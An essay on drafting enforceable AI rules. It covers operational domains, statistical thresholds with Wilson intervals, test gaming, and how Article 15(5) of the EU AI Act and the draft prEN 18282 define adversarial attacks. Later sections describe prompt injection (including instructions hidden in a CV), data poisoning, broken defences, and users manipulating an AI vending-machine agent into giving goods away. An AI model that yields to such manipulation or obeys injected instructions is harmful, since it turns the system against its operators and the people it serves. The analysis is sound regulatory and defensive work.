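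Good instructions for the scan reader would name scanner A and its software version, describe the women in the test data and warn that performance was lower on scanner B. The hospital could then check its own scanners against the instructions before buying the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to take measures to follow the instructions. As far as the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

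Article 10(4) applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which the provider defines, so a provider that intends its system for one hospital needs data suited only to that hospital. Under Article 42, systems trained and tested on data "reflecting" the intended setting are presumed to comply, but the article does not specify how closely the data must reflect it. The Act also has no general equivalent of the European rule that a driving system must itself recognise the edge of its domain. Article 14 leaves much of that task to the people overseeing the system, who must be able to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. But a radiologist may be unable to tell that an image falls outside the training data because of a change in contrast too slight to notice.

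### Drawing the domain too narrowly

A manufacturer that chooses its own domain can choose an easy one. The provider of the scan reader could restrict it to scanner A, and every missed tumour on scanner B would then look like the hospital's mistake. A regulator should sometimes want such a restriction, because an honest one keeps a weak product away from patients it would fail, and hospitals that use scanner B will buy something else. The restriction is a problem when it exists only to shift blame and the provider expects customers to ignore it.

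Europe's new rules for automated parking have a small version of the problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to selling such vehicles in unlimited numbers. It requires tests with the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, as specified by the manufacturer. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore in principle pass the object tests with a dummy of an older child. The toddler has some protection, because another clause requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with people in its path, and the authority sets the pass criteria and may require additional scenarios. But the authority should also specify the test object.

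Narrowing the domain does not always make the legal test easier. The EU's driving regulation measures unreasonable risk against a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the same domain. People also drive better on dry roads in daylight, so a manufacturer that excludes rain is compared with better human driving.

The law usually counters blame-shifting by making providers account for foreseeable misuse. Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. If a hospital has both scanners in one corridor, a provider can foresee that somebody will eventually send the wrong image to the system. It is also foreseeable that drivers will switch on Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The parking rules go further by requiring the vehicle to go directly to a safe stop when it detects misuse.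 A provider that advertises the scan reader as suitable "for any screening service" will also find it harder to rely on a restriction on page 40 of the manual.

A legislature can also set a minimum domain. An illustrative clause, again with placeholder numbers:

> The approved test record shall cover every scanner model used for at least 5% of examinations in the national screening programme. A provider may exclude any other scanner model only if the system automatically rejects its images.

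If scanner B is common enough, the provider now has to test it and disclose the 75%, even if that result leads to a ban on using the system with that scanner. The 5% cut-off limits the cost of testing. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, collecting the 200 cancers required by the first illustrative clause takes about 25,000 ordinary examinations for each scanner model. Testing all 36 combinations of model and software in the British audit this way would take about 900,000. A minimum domain that covered everything would keep small developers out and probably delay good systems.

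### Conditions nobody listed

Even a list written in good faith leaves out some conditions. The European list for cars includes rain, fog and light, but not wildfire smoke. California and the EU define a domain in open-ended terms ("including, but not limited to"). This helps a regulator, but it does not settle whether a condition missing from the manufacturer's own list falls within the domain.

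A law should treat unlisted conditions as inside the system's domain, because the provider knows the system best and can add an exclusion. Existing rules on automated driving support this approach. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, treats automated systems as capable of managing "all driving situations reasonably expected" within their domain, and the EU's driving regulation requires vehicles to handle reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios there. Providers would respond with catch-all exclusions such as "unsuitable for images of inadequate quality". The law can limit these by recognising an exclusion only if the user or the system could identify the condition before anyone relied on the output.

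That makes it attractive to require systems to detect when they have left the domain, but detectors make mistakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans come from outside the domain, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the others. It catches 95 of the 100 scans from outside the domain but also flags 495 from inside it, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Sending 590 scans to a human reader is tolerable, but stopping a car 495 times unnecessarily is not. Stopping can also do harm, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The parking rules allow for one kind of false alarm. If a brief location error makes a vehicle appear to have left its domain, the vehicle may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

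Conditions for images are hard to list because the relevant differences between images often have no names. "Scanner A, version 4" is a useful label, but two scanners with that label can produce different contrast. The training-data baseline therefore works better here than the design domain. A regulator could require the provider to keep a fixed sample of its test images, or statistics about them where privacy rules prevent keeping the images, so that an inspector can compare new images with the old ones without first naming the difference.

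Conditions are even harder to state for language systems. A provider can restrict a chatbot to questions about train tickets, but a passenger may ask about tickets in dialect, with a joke, or while describing a medical emergency on the platform. A general-purpose model may have no restriction at all. The closest parallel in driving is a level 5 vehicle, which can drive anywhere and whose domain ISO describes as unlimited. Because no input falls outside an unlimited domain, a provider cannot claim that a user went outside it, and a regulator cannot use it to prove a shift.

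## Choosing the duty, the measure and the threshold

Once the conditions are in writing, the drafter has to decide what the provider owes within them. Suppose a provider declares that its scan reader detects 92% of tumours on scanner A, but after the spring software upgrade the reader detects only 85%. Whether the provider has broken the law depends on whether its duty is to reach a fixed score, declare a score and keep to it, follow a process, or take reasonable care.

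### Four kinds of duty

A fixed score is the easiest threshold to explain. If the law requires 90% on every scanner, the upgraded system is in breach at 85%, and every provider has to meet the same figure. But the legislature has to know enough to pick the number, and one number rarely suits everyone. A 90% rule would allow a system that finds 90% of tumours into a hospital whose radiologists find 95%, and would ban one that finds 85% from a region with no radiologists.

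If the threshold is a score that the provider chooses and declares, the legislature needs less technical knowledge, and the provider can hardly complain that the figure is unreasonable. Article 15(3) of the AI Act makes providers declare their accuracy but does not require them to keep to the declared level. A regulator would have to find that duty in the words "perform consistently" in Article 15(1). Article 15(3) also covers only accuracy, although Article 13 requires the instructions to give the tested level of robustness too. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which helps a court interpret the article but does not provide a figure. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I,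 such as medical devices.

A provider that knows its system reaches 92% can also declare 85%, and then the upgrade costs it nothing.

A process duty might require the provider to retest after every upgrade, keep the results and investigate any fall in performance. Colorado's rule for insurers is a duty of this kind. An inspector can prove a breach from a missing file within days, without waiting for cancers to appear, and the provider is responsible only for things it controls. But a provider can follow the process perfectly and still sell a bad system.

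*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven checks for Article 15. It classes five as tests and two as controls, meaning organisational safeguards, but some of the tests are closer to process checks. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", and for drift detection, whether the provider has a way to monitor changes in the data. None of the seven has a passing score, so the upgraded scan reader could satisfy the drift check at 85% as long as its provider had monitoring in place.

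Reasonable care means behaving as a careful provider would. Like other broad wording, it covers unforeseen failures, and it becomes more demanding as technology improves. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry did not generally carry them. A court might similarly decide that careful providers retest after a scanner upgrade. Until then, providers and inspectors have to guess whether the law requires it. Whether such wording is definite enough to support a penalty is partly a constitutional question.

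### When precision is worth its cost

The classic account of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow uses "standard" to mean open wording such as "reasonable care", not a technical standard from a body like ISO. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while whoever judges the case decides a standard's content afterwards.

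Rules generally cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they require, and so does every court. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will need the answer:

a rule is cheaper if number of uses > extra cost of writing it ÷ saving per use

Suppose the studies needed to fix a detection threshold cost €2 million more than writing "appropriate level", and a fixed threshold saves €50,000 in expert advice each time a provider, hospital or court applies the law. The savings cover the extra cost after 40 uses. A screening product on sale to hundreds of hospitals will easily reach that number, but an algorithm that a single national transplant service uses probably won't.

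Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply work out how it applies to them. A hospital can compare a measured 85% with a 90% threshold in a moment, but it needs a lawyer and a statistician to judge whether 85% is "appropriate".

He also separates precision from complexity. "90% on every scanner" is a simple rule, and a different figure for each of the 36 combinations of machine and software in the British audit would be a complex one, but both are fixed in advance. A judge applying "reasonable care" may end up considering all of those combinations too.

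Rules for machine learning cost more than this arithmetic implies, because their numbers go out of date. If the regulator has to repeat its €2 million study every two years, the 40 uses must also occur within two years. Precise thresholds therefore make most sense for common systems with a settled measure of success, and mammography is among the best candidates. Open wording also has a drawback, because large providers can act first and so influence what later counts as reasonable.

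### Robustness of what, and to what

Somebody has to choose the measure, whatever the duty. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) groups the information missing from Article 15 under two questions.

"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that must stay stable. For a filter that selects videos for children, the priority would be precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, even if the filter blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves it detects, and accept false alarms. "Robustness to what" refers to the changes the system must withstand, such as a new scanner, a blurred image or a deliberate attack.

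Two published studies used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The researchers working on kidney cancer tested their system against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The researchers working on tuberculosis trained their system on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each study could support a claim of "robustness", but success on American X-rays is no evidence that a system can resist an attacker.

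Both studies measured AUC before and after the change. A law that used AUC as its only measure would have missed the excess recalls in the London mammography deployment.

The AI Act leaves the measuring methods for later. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities. It sets no deadline and puts no duty on providers. Tamponi and colleagues want the European standards bodies to keep a public repository of recommended tests for each field, to which providers could propose additions, because a benchmark can become obsolete within months. (Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail.)

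Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, turn the two questions into something closer to a form. A testable claim, in their account, names the object, the behaviour, the condition and the acceptance criterion. For the scan reader:

- Object: version 4 of the system, including the filter that sends unfamiliar images to a human reader.
- Behaviour: detecting tumours.
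- Condition: images from scanner A after the spring upgrade.
- Acceptance criterion: at least 89% detected.

A brochure that calls the system "robust to changes in imaging equipment" gives only an object and a vague condition, so an inspector could not use the claim.

Their wider project was to find out what any robustness audit should include. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, such as stating the scope of the claim and checking the quality of the test data. In July and August 2026 they asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, which nobody has rated.

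These ratings are weaker support than they sound, because the respondents did not try the requirements in real audits. The researchers recruited through GitHub and LinkedIn, 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and only a third reported having audited or assessed robustness. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check its data. A legislature needs to know whether two inspectors with the same form would reach the same verdict on the same system, and Owotogbe and colleagues leave that to future research.

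They advise standards bodies not to prescribe a single test, metric or threshold for everyone, and instead to have auditors justify their choices. Of their respondents, 83% agreed with requiring standardised metrics and 11% disagreed, the most disagreement with any requirement. A statute could just require all four parts of the claim and leave the regulator for each field to fill them in. If the provider fills them in, every inspection could become an argument about whether its justification was good enough.

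### China's pass rates

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds where the AI Act uses qualitative terms. It mainly concerns generative AI services, such as chatbots, that can shape public opinion. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a full translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* links such standards to the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The 90% threshold is therefore largely a measure of acceptable speech, but the way it works is still instructive.

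| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
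| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

Other drafters should also use the two refusal rates together, because a chatbot that refused every question would easily pass the first two tests but fail the third.

The standard also has weaknesses. The 90% figure is in the main text, but the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the pass marks for filtered training data are in an appendix marked "for reference". A provider could therefore test only 50 questions and still claim to have met the 90% requirement. "GB/T" denotes a recommended standard, although the introduction says the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services.

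The overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one subject, much as the first hospital's 93% hid the 75% on scanner B. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of 17 of the risks. Terrorism, separatism, ethnic hatred and subversion are four of these, and together they could make up just 200 of the 2,000 questions. A model could then fail every question on all four and still score 90% overall.

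The pass mark also does not allow for luck in which questions are drawn. A model that would fail 11% of the questions in a 2,000-question bank should not pass, but it would score at least 90% on about 9% of random draws of 1,000 questions. The test method does not limit the number of draws, and after ten the model would have about a 60% chance of having passed at least once.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the drafters, so large companies can presumably meet the pass marks. But CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

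### One clause, two samples

For the scan reader, a duty to keep to a declared score might begin like this:

> The provider shall declare the system's detection rate on each scanner model. The rate in use shall not fall more than three percentage points below the declared rate.

The provider declares a sensitivity of 92% for scanner A, so the floor is 89%. The three-point margin is a value judgement that the legislature has to make, not a statistician. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, this margin allows 24 more missed cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

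After the upgrade, an inspector collects 100 confirmed cancers from scanner A and finds that the system detected 85. That is below the 89% floor, but a sample of 100 can do so by chance. A system that still detected 92% of cancers in the long run would detect 88 or fewer in about one in ten such samples. With a new sample every quarter, about 35% of such systems would fall below the floor at least once a year without having changed.

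The inspector therefore needs the range of long-run rates that fit the result. One good way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share detected in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the interval is centred on 83.7% and extends 7.0 points either way, from 76.7% to 90.7%. The floor of 89% lies inside the interval, so the inspector has shown neither breach nor compliance.

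If the inspector collects 400 cases and the system detected 340 of them, the observed rate is still 85%, but the interval narrows to 81.2–88.2%. The whole interval is below 89%, which shows a breach.

(Drafters may prefer Wilson's formula to the simpler one in introductory textbooks because the simple one breaks down near 100%. If a system detects 60 out of 60 cancers, the simple interval has no width at all, as though the system could never miss one. Wilson's runs from 94% to 100%.)

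*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) rightly observes that Articles 9 and 15 do not settle what form the evidence must take. It proposes statistical certificates that a re-test "either confirms or defeats", but overlooks that a re-test can be inconclusive, as the one with 100 cases was.

### Who has to prove it, and with how many cases

The illustrative clause has no rule for undecided results, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what:

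| Detected | 95% Wilson interval | If the regulator must prove breach | If the provider must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 76.7% to 90.7% | Provider wins | Provider loses |
| 340 of 400 | 81.2% to 88.2% | Provider loses | Provider loses |
| 92 of 100 | 85.0% to 95.9% | Provider wins | Provider loses |
| 368 of 400 | 88.9% to 94.3% | Provider wins | Provider loses, narrowly |
| 736 of 800 | 89.9% to 93.7% | Provider wins | Provider wins |

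With 100 cases, any result from 83 to 95 is inconclusive. If the regulator has the burden of proof, a provider that can choose the sample size will want a small one, because the test will probably not prove a breach even if the system is poor. If the system's long-run rate is 85%, a test of 100 cases proves a breach only about one time in four, and a test of 400 about seven times in ten. For an 80% chance of proving the breach, the regulator needs about 520 cancers, or 65,000 examinations. If the provider has the burden, a good system may fail because the sample is too small. The system in the fourth row matched its declared 92% exactly on 400 cancers, but that result was not enough to prove that its long-run rate was above 89%.

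The fourth row also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The table uses two-sided intervals, which allow for error in both directions. A regulator that only wants to know whether the rate is high enough can use a one-sided limit. At 95% confidence, the lower limit for 368 of 400 then rises to 89.5%, so the provider wins. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used one-sided Wilson limits to decide whether clinical AI could go into use, with groups of 60 to 150 cases. To show 89% by that method, a system would have to get at least 58 of 60 cases right, or 140 of 150.

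The confidence level is also a legal choice. A civil court that asked only whether a breach was more likely than not might find against the provider on a result of 85 out of 100, since most of the interval is below the floor. The 95% describes how often the method works over many samples, not the probability that this provider broke the law. If the statute does not set a level, each party's expert will choose one.

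A better version of the clause, again with placeholder numbers:

> The regulator must test the system on 400 consecutive confirmed cancers imaged on the scanner model, combining cases from different hospitals if necessary. The provider is in breach if the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is more than three percentage points below the declared rate.

Requiring consecutive cases stops either side from picking convenient ones. The count has to combine hospitals, because even the 12 London sites together would need about 11 months to reach 400 at their early pace.

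The burden of proof can also depend on the consequence. Before first use, the provider should have to prove compliance, because it has the system and the test data and no patient depends on the product yet. Before a fine is imposed, the regulator should have to prove a breach. For measures less severe than a fine, a result of 85 out of 100 is poor enough to justify a larger test, and perhaps a second human reader until that test is complete.

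The declared rate needs a confidence interval, as the measured rate does. If the 92% came from 184 detections in 200 cases, the interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%, and the system may have been below the floor on the day it went on sale. The law could require providers to declare the lower limit of the interval. A provider with this result would have to declare 87.4%, while one that detected 1,840 of 2,000 cases could declare 90.7%, which would give providers a reason to test more. Requiring exactly the lower limit would also prevent a provider from declaring a lower rate that is easier to meet.

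Alves and Kalinowski (2026) put similar ideas into a more general form in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*. Their method sets limits for acceptable performance, samples separately from each relevant group, calculates a confidence interval and condenses the result into an index. They tried it on two industrial systems and interviewed AI experts about it. This suggests that companies could use the method, but not that it would survive a lawsuit.

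*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) makes the mix of conditions part of the claim. The organisation using the system files the mix it expects and claims that the average failure rate across that mix is below a threshold. The same scan reader could therefore satisfy the claim at one hospital but not at another. That is reasonable when the hospital makes the claim, because it knows its own scanners, but it would be unfair to the provider if the provider had to make it.

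### Tests that providers learn to pass

The main objection to fixed numbers is that providers will aim at the test and neglect what it was meant to measure. The scan reader's provider could do this easily. The system scores each image and raises an alarm above a certain value, so lowering that value would detect more tumours. A system that recalled every woman would detect 100% of cancers but be useless. The clause above has this loophole, and to close it the clause also needs a maximum recall rate on the same test, similar to China's paired refusal rates.

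In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) define specification overfitting as improving a system on a specified metric at the expense of the underlying requirement or of overall performance. They argue that the AI Act relies on the unstated assumptions that every requirement has a metric that captures it accurately, and that adapting a system to pass will not make it worse in other ways. They examined 74 papers that measured some extra property such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 studied the effect on other metrics, and 59 made no recommendation about how developers should use such metrics. If researchers who face no fines often skip checking the effect on other metrics, a provider with a deadline probably will too.

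A second way to game a test is to learn its answers. China's standard comes close to encouraging this, because one safety measure it suggests is to build a bank of risky test questions, use it to "optimize the model" and then test again. The standard gives this bank a different name from the one for the official 90% test, but its instructions for building the banks don't forbid using the same questions in both. If a model had been optimized on the official questions, its score would be a poor measure of how it handles new ones.

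A product can also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The EU has since added tests on public roads, where traffic and weather vary.

The usual reply to the objection is to hide the test cases or keep changing them. The regulator publishes the metric, the threshold and the method of selecting cases but keeps the cases secret, as an examination board does with its questions. China's standard requires the question banks to change at least once a month, but a provider that assesses itself can see every new question. Screening programmes have an advantage because each year's patients supply images that no developer has trained on.

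Each attempt at a hidden test gives the provider some information about the test cases, so the law should limit the number of attempts. The provider must also be able to challenge errors in the answer key. An independent radiologist could check the key without giving the provider the images.

When the test changes each year, one year's cases may be harder than the last. To check for this, the regulator can keep an old version of the system and run it on each new set. Suppose the old version detects 92% of last year's cancers and 88% of this year's, and the current version, which also scored 92% last year, now scores 87%. Four of the five lost points come from the new cases and only one from changes to the system. This comparison can help the regulator decide whether to fine the provider. Whether hospitals may go on using the system should depend on the actual score of 87%, without adding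 the four points back, because if the cases are harder due to hospitals upgrading their scanners, they are the distribution shift that the law was meant to catch.

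## Specifying deliberate manipulation

A test on 400 consecutive cancers fairly measures how often a scan-reading system fails on ordinary images, because nobody selected those images to fool it. An attacker searches for the one image in thousands on which the system fails, so the failure rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to how the system would perform under attack.

Suppose the reader gives a wrong answer for one in every 10,000 slightly altered copies of a scan. Random noise in the hospital's equipment would rarely produce such a copy. But someone who can try 50,000 different alterations has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that causes a wrong answer, if the tries are independent. Skilled attackers usually need fewer tries, because the result of one helps them choose the next.

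In symbols, an ordinary test estimates the average error over images x with correct answers y. A test against attack looks for the worst permitted change δ to each image:

ordinary error = average of L(f(x), y)

error under attack = average of the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ

Here f is the model, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The drafter's problem is defining "permitted". If attackers may make any change, they can replace the scan with another patient's, and no system could then give the right answer.

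Nobody has found a defence that works in general, even against small changes. In 2018 the computer scientists Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers. They broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own assumptions about the attacker. In 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve defences for chatbots and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A statute that required systems to withstand every attack would therefore put every provider in breach, leaving the regulator to choose which ones to punish.

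### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers attacks separately from accidents. In the text on the European Commission's page, high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Unlike the rule on accidents, this one is not qualified by "as possible", so on its own it would make any successful attack a breach. The next sentence, however, requires only security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A court would probably read the two together and ask whether the provider took appropriate measures, because nobody could comply with the stricter reading.

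The attempts must come from "unauthorised third parties", and the Act defines neither term. A private clinic that earns a fee for every follow-up examination might alter healthy women's scans so that the reader recalls the women. The clinic bought the system, and its staff log in with their own passwords. The provider could argue that the clinic and its staff are neither unauthorised nor third parties, and that Article 15(5) does not oblige it to guard against them. Recital 76 instead refers to "malicious third parties", which would exclude a student who tampers out of curiosity and would not clearly include the clinic.

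The same doubt arises when an authorised user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Users could easily manipulate its decisions, and the office staff were authorised to talk to it. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but similar software would be if a benefits office used it to check claims.

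Suppose an applicant persuades the benefits chatbot to skip its income check. If "unauthorised" refers to access, Article 15(5) does not cover the applicant, because the office gave them an account. If it refers to the alteration, the article covers them, because nobody gave them permission to switch off the check.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice over a computer-crime statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant who was allowed to use a licence-plate database had searched it in return for money. The court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, whatever his purpose. The ruling does not bind European courts, but one might find the same reasoning attractive if the fine were large.

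The broader reading of "unauthorised" is still the better one for the AI Act. Article 15(5) lists inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and anyone with ordinary access can submit one. If the article did not cover anyone with a password, it would exclude many of the attacks it lists. "Third parties" is harder to read broadly, because an ordinary reader would not call the system's own user a third party.

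The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act deals with users more directly. It bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those safeguards should allow for foreseeable circumvention. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A provider's lawyer could now argue that Article 15(5) doesn't cover users, because the legislature covers them more directly when it intends to. Adding "including users of the system" to Article 15(5) would rule out that argument.

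The article also covers attackers only if they act "by exploiting system vulnerabilities", another undefined term. Researchers have found altered images that fool practically every kind of neural network, so a provider could argue that these images exploit a property of the technology and not a vulnerability of its product. That argument is weak for images, since the article later lists them among "AI specific vulnerabilities". It is stronger for the chatbot, because a system trained to follow instructions is in a sense working when it follows the wrong person's instructions.

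The article then requires measures against a list of attacks "where appropriate". A provider that trained the scan reader on its own closely guarded archive might decide it needs no measures against data poisoning. The provider may well be right, but Article 15(5) does not itself require it to record its reasons. A drafter could replace "where appropriate" with "unless the provider has recorded why the measure is unnecessary", and an inspector could then ask for the record.

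The list includes "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks, so it is unclear what a provider must detect or respond to. It also covers inputs "designed" to cause a mistake, but an altered image alone may not show whether anyone designed it to do so. A regulator would do better to test the system with altered scans than to wait for an incident and try to prove intent.

The 2026 amendment also added a provision that aligns the cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The provision became applicable on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, 2026). A technical standard is meant to supply most of the detail about attacks on AI.

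### What the draft European standard adds

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out draft cybersecurity specifications for comment in May 2026. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282, was written to support Article 15(5). If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply, so its wording could decide cases.

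The draft defines an adversarial example as an "input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". Its list of terms defines neither "small" nor "significantly different". A change to a scan can be small in brightness, in area or in how visible it is to a radiologist, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another. A sticker on a road sign, for example, covers little of the sign but changes that part completely. It is also unclear whether behaviour is "significantly different" if a scan-reading system's score moves only from 0.49 to 0.51 but crosses the alarm threshold, so that a healthy woman gets a recall letter.

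The definition also leaves out intent, although Article 15(5) includes it. The definition would therefore cover images that cause the reader to make errors after an ordinary software upgrade. The standard's security measures and the rules on accidental shift could then both apply to the same upgrade.

Model evasion is a separate term for an attack in which "the attacker is able to alter correct behaviour" on particular inputs. This definition has no size limit, so it covers the sticker. But it seems to require the attack to succeed, whereas Article 15(5) is about attempts.

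The draft standard defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used to train a model so as to affect the system's behaviour. The definition also covers data "used during inference or retrieval", meaning material the system consults while it is working. Article 15(5) mentions only the training data set, so the standard is broader than the law it supports.

The draft has two terms for attacks through instructions, neither of which appears in the Act. In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives the system instructions to make it behave "contrary to its intended use". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in something the system will process later, such as a document or web page. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions to a recruitment system in a CV.

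A planted web page could count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A provider might reasonably be unsure which measures to follow, because the draft sets them out separately for each attack. For data poisoning, it has separate clauses for each stage of the Act's sequence: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For threats to generative models, it has a single clause that isn't divided by stage.

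The sequence itself is a sensible answer to the lack of a general defence. Applied to poisoned training images for the scan reader, it might work like this:

- Prevent: accept images only from hospitals whose identity the provider has checked.
- Detect: compare each hospital's images and labels with the rest of the collection.
- Respond: stop training and warn customers who already have the affected version.
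- Resolve: remove the bad images, retrain the model and test it again.
- Control: cap the share of the collection that any one hospital can supply.

A provider can promise to have the last four steps in place, and an inspector can check whether they are, but no provider can promise that the first step will always work. The draft defines "control" as limiting the consequences of attacks over time, which allows for some attacks succeeding.

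Defining the five stages does not settle how well a system must resist manipulation, and the draft leaves much of that to the provider. Under its scope clause, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its introduction lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify them in its technical documentation. Some freedom is necessary, because a defence that works for image classifiers may not exist for chatbots. However, the introduction does not require the alternative to work as well as the technique it replaces. A stricter version would let the provider choose its defence but test every defence against the same attack.

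The draft's chapter on testing includes clauses on "attacker knowledge assumptions" and acceptance criteria, both of which an enforceable test needs. The acceptance criteria for all types of attack together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks. If the criteria leave the figures to the provider, the regulator will face the same difficulty as with "appropriate level".

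The public enquiry may not fix these problems in time. Germany's part of it closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 21 October, European Parliament Research reported that only a standard on quality management had been published, so this one was still in development. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists its publication date as 12 January 2027.

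CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards in which a positive enquiry replaces the formal vote, and comments received in the enquiry go into the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for prEN 18282, the published standard could still contain the word "small" even if someone objected to it in July.

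### Access, budget and goal

The American standards agency NIST published its own classification in 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also known as AI 100-2. It is a voluntary reference work and imposes no duties. Its names for attacks mostly match the European ones:

| What the attacker manipulates or takes | AI Act, Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, including data consulted in use | Data poisoning |
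| The model or a pre-trained part | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| An ordinary input, such as a scan | Adversarial example or model evasion | Both terms, defined separately | Evasion |
| Instructions typed by the user | Not named | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack |
| Instructions placed in a document | Not named | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
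| Secret data or the model itself | Confidentiality attack | Confidentiality attack | Privacy attack |

NIST calls an attack through instructions direct if the system's main user carries it out and indirect if a third party does. A court that adopted this usage would conclude that Article 15(5), which refers to "third parties", protected the benefits chatbot from a doctored document but not from an attack by the applicant. But NIST counts both as attacks, and for generative AI it recognises getting round a system's restrictions as an attacker's goal in its own right.

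NIST's description of attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, which security researchers call a threat model, is more useful to a drafter. Testers can check whether a system is "resilient against attacks" only if the requirement specifies the attacker. In a statute, the threat model has to cover the attacker's goal, their access (including what they know about the system), and their limits (how many tries they get and how much they may change).

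The 2026 amendment already sets a rough limit, in words, on which attacks count. Recital 12 covers circumvention "without significant technical modification". Presumably, rephrasing a request falls within that limit and retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals falls outside it. The word "reproducible" also excludes a result that somebody got once by luck. Both terms will cause disputes over borderline cases, but they rule out liability for whatever a determined expert might manage.

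### A test for the scan reader

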